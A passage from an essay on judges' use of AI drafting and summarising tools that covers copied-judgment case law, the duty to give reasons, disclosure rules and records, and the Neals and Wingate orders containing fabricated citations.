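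*AI for Assisting Judicial Decision-making* (2024), an article in the *Australian Law Journal*, argues that AI assistance leaves the duty to give reasons "strained and perhaps broken altogether". That seems too strong for the duty as courts apply it. A drafting tool can make the duty easier for a judge to meet, even if her reasons reveal less about her own work.

### When judges copied one side's argument

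Courts have already dealt with judgments written largely by someone other than the judge. In the leading cases, that person was counsel for the winning side.

The English Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v IG Markets* in May 2013. The Crinions, a father and son, had lost more than €2 million on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. The son claimed that his father had opened the accounts without permission, and the father claimed that a company was the real customer. The trial judge believed neither of them. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), he took the Word file of IG Markets' closing argument, adjusted it and issued it as his judgment. The Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment's content came from that file.

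The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports their lawyers' argument that whether the judge had really considered the case for himself was "of its nature unknowable", so only the impression his judgment gave could matter. The Court of Appeal called the judge's method "thoroughly bad practice" but dismissed the appeal because it found just enough of his own material to show that he had engaged with the defence. A judge may draw heavily on counsel's submissions, even for the reasoning that decides the case, if he acknowledges them and shows independent judgment (New Law Journal, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another*, 2013).

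In the same month, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth after his mother's uterus ruptured. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that doctors had 10 to 15 minutes to deliver him safely and took 23. The trial judge found negligence in a judgment that copied 321 of its 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions, according to Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever*. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and upheld the trial decision in part.

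The Canadian court presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To rebut this presumption, the losing side must show that the copying would lead a reasonable person to believe that the judge never thought the issues through. Copying without attribution is not enough by itself to meet this high threshold. According to a University of Hong Kong summary, the trial judge had rejected some of the family's submissions and discussed some issues in his own words. This supported the presumption.

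Chief Justice McLachlin also defended copying on practical grounds. "Judges are busy," she wrote, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?*. The same argument would excuse much AI drafting.

Two later appeals went the other way. An English employment tribunal dismissed Sue Kemsley's claims against Cambridgeshire County Council in reasons that her side estimated were about 90% copied from the council's submissions. Small changes of wording suggested that the tribunal had given the copied passages some thought, but it had ignored her arguments, and the appeal judge ordered a complete rehearing of the six-day case (Legal Futures' *Tribunal “copied most of ruling” from one side’s submissions*). In *Kelly*, the trial judge had copied 83 paragraphs on one issue almost word for word, changing "inter alia" to "among other things" and inserting "in my view".

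| Case | How much the judge or tribunal copied | Treatment of the losing side's case | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crinion* | 94% of the content | Barely enough engagement | Judgment stood |
| *Cojocaru* | 321 of 368 paragraphs (87%) | Some issues in the judge's own words; some of the winner's points rejected | Copying did not invalidate the judgment |
| Kemsley's case | About 90% | None on important issues | Complete rehearing |
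| *Kelly* | All 83 paragraphs on one issue | None on that issue | New trial |

The judgments that survived appeal differ from those that did not in how they treated the losing side, and hardly at all in how much they copied. Justice Logan explained that the fault in copied reasons "is not plagiarism per se", because an appeal court is not marking an essay. The loser is entitled to reasons that show an independent assessment, and even a scrupulous judge who is short of time can fail to give them.

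A judge who copies a document also copies its omissions. In the 2002 Victorian case, about the design of a prison, the builders complained, among other things, that the designers had overlooked how strong the walls of the end cells had to be. The designers' closing submissions did not deal with this complaint. The judge adopted those submissions almost entirely, and his judgment did not deal with it either. The appeal court could see what had happened because it had both sides' submissions.

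### Applying the test to an AI draft

Suppose the judge in the eviction case signs a draft that a tool wrote from its own summary. An appeal court that asks whether she put her mind to the issues will have neither of the clues it had in the copying cases.

In *Crinion*, one clue to the copying was the opponent's closing argument, which the losing side could compare with the judgment. Sedley remarked that information technology had made copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate. Copying from generative AI is just as easy but harder to prove, because only the judge saw the draft, and if she didn't save it, she cannot make the comparison either.

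The other clue was that the judgment did not address the losing side's case. An advocate's closing argument is written to win, so a judge who copies it tends to leave out the other side's best points. A model asked for a judgment will normally summarise both sides and include a paragraph rejecting one of them. In a 2019 New South Wales case, Justice Brereton, dissenting, reviewed the judgments that had been upheld despite heavy copying. Each also referred to the evidence or the other side's submissions, or added some reasoning. An AI draft can contain all of these before the judge has read anything.

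The AI draft is less troubling than the judgment in *Crinion* in that it will look fairer. The tool belongs to neither party, so using it doesn't give the impression of taking sides that copying one party does. But the draft could easily be less reliable, because nobody has attacked it, whereas the opposing side attacked counsel's submissions at a hearing.

The presumption of integrity then carries much more weight than it did in 2013. Without the source, a losing party can usually rebut it only if the draft contains something no attentive judge would have signed, such as a fabricated citation. The test would catch careless judges only if their tools made crude mistakes.

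Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, points to a stricter line of Australian authority. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider representations about whether land was sacred to Aboriginal women, but relied on a summary. The court held that he had to know what the representations contained. In Justice Kiefel's words, "A mere summary of them cannot suffice", because he would then be considering somebody else's view of them. The case concerned a minister's duty under one statute, but Justice Kiefel took the meaning of "consider" from the judicial context.

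Under that approach, the eviction judge failed in her duty by relying on the summary, however good her reasons look. This rule is better than the one in the copying cases because it addresses what she read instead of what she signed, but it is harder to enforce. Pasquale accepts that it may be very difficult to tell afterwards whether a decision-maker considered the losing side's arguments, and that it would be unreasonable to demand that a minister read every page of a 700-page file. He would still insist that decision-makers read the core arguments and the points that might decide the case.

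### Reasons that arrive after the result

Even a judge who reads everything can write reasons that conceal why she decided as she did. Suppose a case depends on whether she believes the landlord or the tenant about a telephone call, and she finds them about equally convincing. The tool proposes an order for the landlord. She goes back to her notes, finds three points in his favour and writes them up. If the tool had proposed an order for the tenant, she would have found three points in the tenant's favour.

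Everything she writes is true and she believes it. But her reasons leave out the deciding factor, and neither the tenant nor an appeal court can discover it. The judge in *Crinion* had at least heard the evidence before he chose whose file to use.

Some systems encourage this order of work. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a tool recommend rulings on contested unemployment benefits, with an analysis of the evidence. The department expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs each ruling, and if the referee disagrees with the tool, the department investigates the discrepancy. As with Kentucky's bail sheet, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, and here the tool also supplies the reasons for agreeing.

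Another problem is that the reasons a model gives for its answer may not be what produced that answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar's distinction between faithful and merely plausible explanations applies to a whole draft judgment as much as to a single score.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and asked whether the state had violated Article 10 of the Convention and why. The Court's four-step test asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students rated the model's reasoning on 22 of the cases against the Court's.

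The model went through nearly all the reasoning steps even without instructions on how to reason, and the students rated the thoroughness of its steps between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the instructions. Its predictions matched the Court's decisions in 77% to 82% of cases. The Court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done as well, give or take one case. The quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right, with a correlation of 0.08. Thoroughness averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones.

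In one case about printouts posted to a prisoner, the model's answer was tentative on whether the interference was lawful, while the Court's was firm. The answer also missed the practical point that decided the case, that prison staff cannot reasonably check large numbers of printouts and photocopies for hidden messages.

The study is small, covering one model and one article of the Convention. The correlation is based on 60 ratings, of which only about a dozen can have involved a wrong prediction. The facts came from the Court's own judgments, so the Court had already done the hard work of establishing them. The raters were students working under an expert, and about half of the cases may have been in the model's training data. The figures can't be applied to other kinds of dispute or to newer models.

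Raina and colleagues also did not test directly whether the stated reasons produced the answers. They could not, because OpenAI does not release the model's internal reasoning. The model used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (short pieces of text) per case on this hidden reasoning, often more than on the answer itself, and the summary meant to describe it was often empty. Raina and colleagues infer that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its reasons led to the decision.

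How much this matters depends on what the judge does with the draft. If she treats its reasoning as an argument, tests each step against the file and is persuaded, the reasons become hers, and it makes little difference how the model reached them. She goes wrong if she treats the reasoning as testimony and trusts the answer because the explanation sounds right. In the 22 cases, a judge who did that would have relied on a signal that carried almost no information.

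### Human judges rationalise too

A defender of AI drafting can reply that judges have always done these things. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and build the argument afterwards. Clerks draft judgments, and in 2013 an English judge's judgment was allowed to stand although 94% of it came from counsel. The law has never clearly required judges to disclose their true motives, and scholars disagree about whether it should. A careful judge with a good tool may compare rather well with how judges actually work.

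Much of this is right, and it defeats any argument that AI spoils a previously pure process. There are three replies, of unequal strength.

One reply is that a judge can be questioned. In a hearing, advocates can press her on a provisional view before she commits to it, and on a panel, her colleagues can ask what a paragraph means. The judge in the *Loomis* case had to explain his use of the risk score at a later hearing. He said the sentence would have been the same without it, but people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, which limits the force of this reply.

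A stronger reply concerns later cases. If a judge writes that an agent's email can bind a landlord, the next tenant's lawyer will quote that sentence to her, and she must follow it or explain why the new case is different. This is McHugh's third purpose, and it gives her a reason to care about wording that seemed harmless in the first case. A chatbot that drafts for the next landlord has no earlier position to keep to. The reply is weaker for findings of fact, which decide most trials but rarely matter outside the case.

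The last is that the judge signs as author. Her signature makes her accountable for the judgment, but signing takes little effort and is not evidence of what she did beforehand.

Questioning judges and holding them to their words are useful safeguards only if the judges have mastered their reasons. A judge who could defend each step without going back to the tool has mastered them, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. The same standard works for reasons drafted by clerks. Pasquale rejects the comparison with clerks partly because, he argues, a language model only predicts the next piece of text, whereas a clerk has some experience of the world that the facts describe. That argument will persuade only people who already think prediction cannot amount to reasoning. He argues more convincingly that the comparison is irrelevant because *Tickner v Chapman* would also rule out relying on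 a human assistant's summary.

### Rights to an explanation

A litigant in the European Union might look to two other laws for what a judgment leaves out. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs the use of personal data and usually helps little. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 15 entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. But a judge who considers a tool's output and then decides has not made a solely automated decision.

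Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made the right broader and clearer. In *SCHUFA*, on 7 December 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A score that judges almost always followed might, by analogy, count as the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025, the Court held that the person must be told, in terms a layperson can follow, which personal data the system used, how it weighed them and, where useful, whether different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Eric Loomis could check his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire but was not told how they were weighed.

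Few litigants could use these rulings against a judge. The judge in Dane County departed from the tool too often for the decisions to be called automatic. Prison staff in Catalonia rarely change a rating, so their decisions come closer to being automatic, but the GDPR leaves most data processing for criminal justice to a separate directive. Data protection authorities also cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Even if litigants got an explanation, it would describe how the system handled the data, and they mainly want to know what the judge did with the output.

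Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to that question, because it also covers decisions that a judge takes with a system's help. The court or judge may have to explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right to this explanation applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. It's unclear whether a tool must help with both legal research and applying the law to the facts to be on the Act's list, or whether one is enough. A general chatbot that its maker never intended for courts may fall outside the list. The maker of a listed system can also conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The rules for listed systems now start in December 2027, so the right may be of little practical use before then.

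Both rights also belong only to the person affected, whereas published reasons are for everybody. Hendrickx considers whether a stronger duty to state reasons could fill the gap, and acknowledges that such a duty has limits. A judge could reasonably be asked to explain whether the tool's output changed her first assessment, which is a separate matter from telling the parties that she used a tool. Asking her to explain how the model works seems unrealistic, because few judges have the training and the specialist methods for explaining models give only approximations.

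For most litigants, then, the judgment is the only explanation they can insist on, and the quality of its paragraphs matters a great deal.

### Two paragraphs on the same point

In this variation on the eviction case, the tenant finds the email and produces it at the hearing. The landlord answers that his agent had agreed only to wait for the other half of the rent. Both paragraphs are invented. The first is adequate:

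> The landlord says that his agent agreed only to wait for the other half of the rent. I do not accept that. In her email of 2 March, the agent offered to "take £400 a month until the builders leave" and did not mention any later payment. Nobody asked the tenant for the balance until September, although the agent wrote to her about other things in April and June. In return for the lower rent, the tenant let the builders use two rooms, which the lease did not oblige her to do. The landlord gave up the £2,400, and the tenant does not owe it.

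The second is fluent but empty:

> The court has given careful consideration to the correspondence on which the tenant relies and to the landlord's evidence in response. While the court recognises the difficulties that building work may cause, it must also have regard to the clear terms of the lease and to the importance of certainty for both parties. Viewed in the round, the evidence does not establish a binding agreement to reduce the rent. The arrears of £2,400 are accordingly due.

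| What the losing side needs | Adequate paragraph | Empty paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Its own argument, fairly stated | The landlord's claim that the agent only agreed to wait | "The correspondence on which the tenant relies" |
| The evidence that decided the point | The words of the email; no demand until September | "The evidence", "viewed in the round" |
| The legal step | The tenant gave something in return | No indication whether the email was too vague, the agent lacked authority, or the tenant gave nothing in return |
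| Something to contest | The meaning of the email, the dates, the terms of the lease | Only the result |

A quick way to detect an empty paragraph is to reverse its conclusion and see whether it still makes sense. Changing "does not establish" to "establishes" and adjusting the last sentence leaves the second paragraph as smooth as before, but makes the first contradict its own facts. The model in the study by Raina and colleagues had a related weakness, tending to be vague where the Court was firm.

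On its own, the second paragraph would probably fail the Australian test, because it gives no reason for rejecting the tenant's main argument. It might pass as part of a forty-page judgment, since appeal courts read reasons as a whole.

A model could also write the first paragraph if given the email and the right instructions, so the paragraph doesn't prove that the judge did the thinking. But its advantage is that the landlord can check every sentence in it, and a judge who had not understood the point would be taking a risk by signing it. Lawyers Weekly's *Judge’s copy and paste job gives Sydney firm a second chance* reports that the appeal court in *Kelly* singled out the copied passages on witnesses' credibility, contentious value judgments and legal conclusions as matters that "required independent consideration". A judge should write those passages herself, before she opens any draft.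 A tool can do less harm with the history of the proceedings and the undisputed facts.

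## Recording and disclosing the use of AI

A landlord who loses his case can check every fact in a well-reasoned judgment and still not know whether the judge found those facts herself or used an AI tool to find them. He can learn this only if she records and discloses her use of AI. People use "disclosure" for three separate acts, which serve different forms of accountability.

An *internal record* is a note on the court's file of what the tool did and how the judge checked it. It serves decisional accountability, because an appeal court can use it to work out what the judge read, and probity accountability, because an auditor can use it to see what judges do with a tool the court pays for. *Notice to the parties* serves decisional accountability, because they can object to the tool only if they know about it. A *public statement* in the judgment serves explanatory accountability, because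 it shows any reader how the reasons came about.

A court can disclose its use of AI without keeping records of it, and vice versa. If a judge publishes a statement about using AI but deletes the tool's output, nobody can check the statement. No litigant will think to ask for a court's records, however complete, if the court tells no one that it used AI.

### What judges have disclosed

One of the clearest British examples of a judge disclosing the use of AI is McNall's (2025) decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a procedural dispute about tax. Eleven taxpayers, with about £15 million at stake, wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. McNall granted part of their request without a hearing. Under a separate heading at the end of the decision, he wrote that he had used AI to produce it.

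He had used it mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The tool was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges use through their own secure platform. He thought the case suitable because both sides had put their whole position in writing and nobody's honesty was in question. He noted that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so here.

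This is a good statement that covers most of what a party would ask first. The decision also lists the five written submissions he considered, so the parties can guess what went into the tool. But it doesn't include the summaries or the prompts, so they can't check for omissions. They also seem to have learned about the AI from the decision, which doesn't mention asking them beforehand.

McNall was stricter with HMRC than with himself. If a document no longer existed, HMRC had to state when it last held the document and what had happened to it, and he warned that an assertion in its submissions was not evidence. His own assurance about the summaries is also an assertion. The comparison is a little unfair, because a judge is not a party and doesn't give evidence in a case he is deciding, but it suggests what a useful record would contain.

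Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeal judge, used AI for much less but disclosed far more about it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (May 2024), an insurer had refused to cover a man who faced a claim over a trampoline he had set into the ground. One question was whether installing the trampoline was "landscaping". Newsom (2024) spent hours on the question, found the dictionaries unhelpful, and had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. He printed his questions in an appendix with the answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The court decided the case on another ground.

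In September of the same year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Rosenbaum (2024), another judge on the panel, interpreted the phrase using dictionary definitions of its two words. Newsom asked the chatbot Claude twice and got slightly different answers. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. He named the versions and printed the question, the date and all 30 answers, which consistently tied the phrase to bodily contact or some physical device. He also admitted that he had first repeated the question within one chat, where the earlier exchange might have affected the answer.

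Anybody can repeat Newsom's queries or argue that he asked the wrong question. But a question about an English phrase contains nothing confidential, and neither set of answers decided a case (precedent settled *Deleon*). A judge who had used a tool to summarise a family's medical records would find it much harder to be as open.

The fullest disclosure of 2026 so far may be in a family case, *Re B* (Hesford, 2026), about a child whose parents both have learning and cognitive difficulties. Hesford gave judgment on 6 May after a five-day hearing, then used the judges' version of Copilot to turn it into a simplified summary and bullet points. According to the Law Gazette, she attached both with the agreement of all the parties. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* quotes her explaining that intermediaries, who help people follow proceedings,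 would use them in discussions with the parents.

The tool's input and output therefore appear side by side, so any reader can compare them. The parents are probably least able to do that, so it is important that their lawyers and intermediaries check. The AI had no part in the decision, which the judge had already made. The same is true when AI helps to anonymise judgments. In New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, now Chancellor of the High Court, describes how AI suggests changes to a finished judgment and the judge accepts or rejects them. The public now knows about this practice, but not which judgments it affected.

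All these judges volunteered the information, so their cases don't show how many others use AI without mentioning it. Kyrou (2026), who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, told Canadian judges in June that he knew of no case in which anyone had criticised an Australian judge or tribunal member for using AI in decisions. They may use it carefully or not at all, or nobody may have found out.

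### What the rules require

The Victorian Law Reform Commission compared the rules on disclosure by judges in the report it delivered in October 2025. An appendix to the report, *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, lists more of them. Rules marked "by October 2025" in the table may be older, because that is the date of the report.

| Place or body | Date | What the judge or court should do | Who learns of the use |
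|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala, India | By October 2025 | Keep an audit of every use of AI and of the human check | The court |
| New South Wales | November 2024 | Require staff to tell the judge when they use generative AI for research | The judge |
| Australian chief justices' conduct guide | March 2026 | Encourage staff to discuss their use of AI with the judge | The judge |
| South Korea, a judicial research society | February 2025 | Give enough information where AI significantly affects a defendant's right to a defence | The defendant |
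| Colombia | By October 2025 | Disclose whether, how and which AI tools contributed to a decision | The parties and the public |
| UNESCO draft | May 2025 | Disclose AI drafting, and mark the text with quotation marks and a citation | The parties and the public |
| California | By October 2025 | Consider disclosing generative AI used to create content for the public | Possibly the public |
| England and Wales | April 2025 | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Nobody, unless the judge volunteers it |
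| New Zealand | By October 2025 | No need to disclose use of a chatbot | Nobody, unless the judge volunteers it |

Two other entries in the Commission's comparison don't belong there. The Commission counts the Federal Court of Canada among the courts that require disclosure, but that court promised to consult the public before using AI to make its judgments, which wouldn't tell a litigant whether AI was used in her case. The Illinois policy that the Commission lists as not requiring disclosure is about pleadings, which the parties write.

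UNESCO's use of quotation marks works for an AI passage that a judge pastes in unchanged, but not for the AI summary in the eviction case, which left out the email in which the landlord's agent agreed to take half rent. Even if the judge had written every word of her reasons herself, leaving nothing to put in quotation marks, the summary would still have determined the outcome.

The Commission recommended that individual judges should not have to disclose supportive uses. It reasoned that there is less need to disclose a tool that doesn't affect the outcome, and proposed that courts publish an inventory of the tools available to judges. The inventory is a good idea, mainly for probity accountability, because it shows what a court has bought. But a tenant who learns from it that the court has a summarising tool still doesn't know whether the judge used it on her file. The exemption also depends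 on somebody being able to tell whether the tool affected the outcome, but the judge in the eviction case would have sincerely said it didn't.

### Whether judges should have to disclose

The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot contest a use of AI they do not know about. The New York City Bar Association, whose report the Commission summarises, adds that disclosure would help appeal courts review decisions and let the public raise concerns about unsuitable tools. The Association recommended seriously considering a change to judicial ethics rules that would require judges to disclose AI used in decision-making.

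Courts already require other people to disclose their use of AI. Under a practice note that the Federal Court of Australia issued on 16 April 2026, which Kyrou quotes, anyone who files a document must disclose in it if AI summarised the information on which a witness relies. A judge who had AI summarise the same evidence would have no such duty under the Australian conduct guide. The difference can be justified because a witness's statement is evidence and its origin affects its weight, whereas a judge's reasons are open to appeal. But that justification is weak where the summary's faults don't appear in the judge's reasons.

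Opponents reply that judges have never had to disclose what their clerks do. The Supreme Court of Victoria told the Commission that legal rules protect the confidentiality of work between judges and their associates, because how judges do that work is a matter for them. If a clerk's summary can stay private, it's not obvious why a tool's summary should have to be disclosed. One difference is that a careless clerk affects one judge's cases, while a tool that tends to overlook emails affects every judge who uses it. Litigants could notice the pattern only if they knew which cases the tool had been used in.

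Disclosure could also start arguments about the tool instead of the case. If the judge in the eviction case mentions the summary, the losing side might ask for a copy, then the prompt, then earlier versions, and the court would have to rule on each request. In a busy housing court, that could easily take more time than the tool saved. Most of these disputes could be prevented by a rule that using an approved tool is not in itself a ground of appeal, and that a party who wants the record must first identify something in the file that the judgment overlooked.

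Such a rule works better if the parties see the summary before the judge decides. The tenant in the eviction case has no lawyer and may not realise how much the email matters, but she might well notice that a list of the main events leaves out the agreement about half rent. A summary of documents both sides already have reveals nothing new. Showing it to the parties would resemble the Italian practice of letting them watch the minutes on a second screen. It would add some days to each case and could lead to arguments about emphasis, so the judge should ask the parties only to point out missing documents and factual mistakes.

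Disclosure could also lower trust without improving any decision. Justice Perry of the Federal Court of Australia, whom the Commission quotes, believes that using AI to express judicial reasoning could undermine public confidence, however limited the use. In the experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, human review of the algorithm's recommendation removed the overall gap in perceived fairness. A statement that describes the judge's check may therefore reduce trust less than a bare mention of AI. This evidence about disclosure is only indirect, because the participants were judging algorithms that recommended a result, not a judge who had used AI to summarise a litigant's file.

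The same experiment is a reason not to judge a disclosure rule by its effect on trust, because even a minimal review closed that gap in trust. If litigants would trust a judgment less for knowing how the judge prepared it, that is a reason for her to prepare it differently or explain it better, and a poor reason to withhold that information from them.

A duty to disclose AI use can cover only the use a judge knows about. Kyrou, who does not knowingly use AI, notes that judges cannot be sure whether their research tools or software contain AI that the supplier hasn't mentioned. His example is Copilot, which can change the substance of a text when proofreading it, as well as correct typing errors. The court should therefore find out from suppliers which products contain AI and tell the judges, since no judge can do that alone.

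A sensible disclosure rule would depend on the task. A judge should disclose that a tool summarised evidence, searched for law, scored a person or drafted reasons, because each of these can change what she decides or how she explains it. She need not disclose spell-checking. A standard statement that "the court may have used AI" would be useless, because readers could not tell from it whether a tool had corrected punctuation or proposed the result.

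### A model record

In this version of the eviction case, the judge discovers the missing email by reading the file. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Who needs it | What confidentiality forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The court's approved assistant, version of 1 October | The appeal court; technical staff, who can trace every affected case if that version proves faulty | Publishing security settings |
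| Task | "List the main events in these documents, with page numbers"; no drafting | The parties, the appeal court and the public | Publishing a request that repeats private facts |
| Material entered | The tenant's documents, pages 1–180 | The parties, who can spot a missing document; the appeal court | Repeating sealed or medical material in the record, which should give page numbers only |
| Output kept | The first list, saved unedited | The appeal court; the parties | Publishing private facts; showing one party material that the other may withhold |
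| Checks made | Judge read all emails and messages, and compared the bank statements with the rent account | The parties, the appeal court and auditors | Revealing her provisional view of a witness |
| Changes made | Added the agent's email of 2 March, which the list left out | Auditors, who count omissions; the appeal court | Releasing changes to draft reasons, which show her deliberations |
| Person responsible | The judge; a clerk ran the tool | Everyone needs the judge's name; the court needs the clerk's | Publishing the clerk's name without need |

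A judge's request to the AI can be the most revealing entry in the record. If a judge typed "give reasons for rejecting the tenant's claim" before reading the file, an appeal court would want to know, but the secrecy of deliberations would normally protect that request from disclosure. One compromise would be to record every request, release those for summaries and research, and let only the appeal court see those for help with the reasons.

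A record of the material a judge entered into an AI tool would also reveal any breach of confidentiality. According to the Commission, guidance in England, Hong Kong and New Zealand bars judges from putting private information into public chatbots, and Hong Kong's judges should report any suspected breach to the head of their court. The stricter code for non-judicial members of Kyrou's tribunal forbids them to enter any case data into generative AI, so their record should contain only general research questions.

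The Commission heard that judges in Victoria worry about the risk to their privacy and reputation if their searches and prompts become known. If keeping a record is burdensome, some judges might use personal accounts instead, and the court would have no record of that use. The software could fill in the version, the request, the material and the output automatically, so the judge would need to write only a few lines about her checks and changes.

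Her public statement can then be short:

> I used the court's AI assistant to list the main events in the tenant's documents. I read her emails and messages in full and added the agent's email of 2 March, which the list had left out. I did not use AI to reach my decision or to write these reasons.

The court should save the AI's output on the day it is produced, because the supplier may withdraw the version the judge used long before an appeal court hears the case.

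## Correcting the decision and dealing with the judge

The saved output of an AI tool becomes useful when somebody suspects that a ruling is wrong. The judge can then withdraw the ruling and decide again, or a higher court can reverse it. A complaint about the judge's conduct is handled separately and can end in advice, a reprimand or, very rarely, the loss of her office. Courts have good reasons for keeping the two apart, but in some cases involving AI it is hard to tell how much is a wrong decision and how much is a failure to do the job.

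### Why courts correct honest mistakes without punishing them

The tenant in the eviction case, who lost her home because an AI summary left out an email, can appeal, but in most countries she could not sue the judge. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and nobody notified the girl. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him, because he had not acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". If his conduct did not defeat immunity, careless use of AI seems unlikely to. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld immunity in such a case.

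Judges are immune from claims for damages over their decisions because every lawsuit disappoints someone. If losing parties could sue the judge, she would have a reason to favour whichever side could better afford to sue. Her decisions can still be appealed, and she can still be disciplined or prosecuted.

There are also limits on disciplining judges. Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone can complain about an American federal judge to the chief judge of the regional appeal court, but the chief judge can dismiss a complaint that is "directly related to the merits of a decision". This fits Geyh's view that honest and competent mistakes call for correction and nothing more. A judge who expected a reprimand for every reversal would play safe, which in a court with a risk score would often mean doing what the tool recommends. The rule therefore also protects judges' willingness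 to override the tool.

The protection from discipline covers only honest, competent mistakes. A judge who reads ten cases and misunderstands one has made such a mistake. A judge who signs a draft that nobody has checked has not exercised her judgment on it, so disciplining her would put no pressure on her judgment. It is hard to prove which of these happened when both rulings contain the same wrong sentence.

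### Two federal orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists them in a letter asking Neals to explain. According to the lawyers, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had never made, included quotations that were not in the decisions it cited, and reported that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. Neals removed the opinion from the court's public docket on 23 July. On 19 August he issued a new one that reached the same result.

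Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. His chambers' rule had been oral, and he has since put it in writing. The court had issued an early draft by mistake, before anyone had done the usual checks.

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public education. His temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, mentioned eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint. It also relied on declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case. PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, takes this list from the later appeal ruling. The order also misquoted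 the law it was blocking.

The state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. He replaced it within three days, removed the original from public view and refused the state's request to restore it, calling the errors "clerical". In October, Wingate (2025) told Grassley's committee that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. He too blamed the failure on an unreviewed draft. A second clerk in his chambers now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case.

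The two letters, dated a day apart, share a sentence word for word: "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Neither judge states whether he had read the draft before the court issued it, although Grassley had asked Neals to describe his own part in the review. Whether each judge had read the draft matters most in deciding if he did anything worse than employ a careless assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) said that the admissions raised questions about how closely the judges check what is issued in their names.

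Both judges said they removed the faulty orders so that nobody would cite them. That is a fair concern, but a court can address it by marking an order as withdrawn and leaving it public. Wingate's original remained publicly available only because the state attached a copy to a motion. Grassley also complained that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, and Neals pointed to a footnote recording that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote is there, but it does not mention the draft's invented quotations or the use of AI.

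Before the judges replied, Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* reported that neither seemed likely to face discipline. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, who considers public pressure and media exposure often the most effective routes to accountability. She also mentioned impeachment, which the newspaper considered a stretch. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* records that Grassley published the replies and commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes. Each judge wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the member of staff. At that stage, the only personal consequences reported were for an intern and a clerk.

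A senator questioning a judge about an order that blocked a politically contested law comes close to the pressure that judicial independence is meant to prevent. Grassley's published questions to Neals were mostly acceptable because they concerned the tool, the checks and the missing record, not who should have won. The judges addressed their replies to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, who passed them on. This keeps some formal distance between a judge and a politician, though probably not much in practice.

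### The Mississippi appeal

Wingate's replacement order still contained an invented case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The local newspaper Mississippi Today reported this within days, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) repeated it for a national audience of lawyers. Wingate nevertheless incorporated the order into a longer-lasting preliminary injunction, and his October letter does not mention *Cousins*. An unreviewed draft cannot explain this error, because the state had warned him about the original before he issued the replacement.

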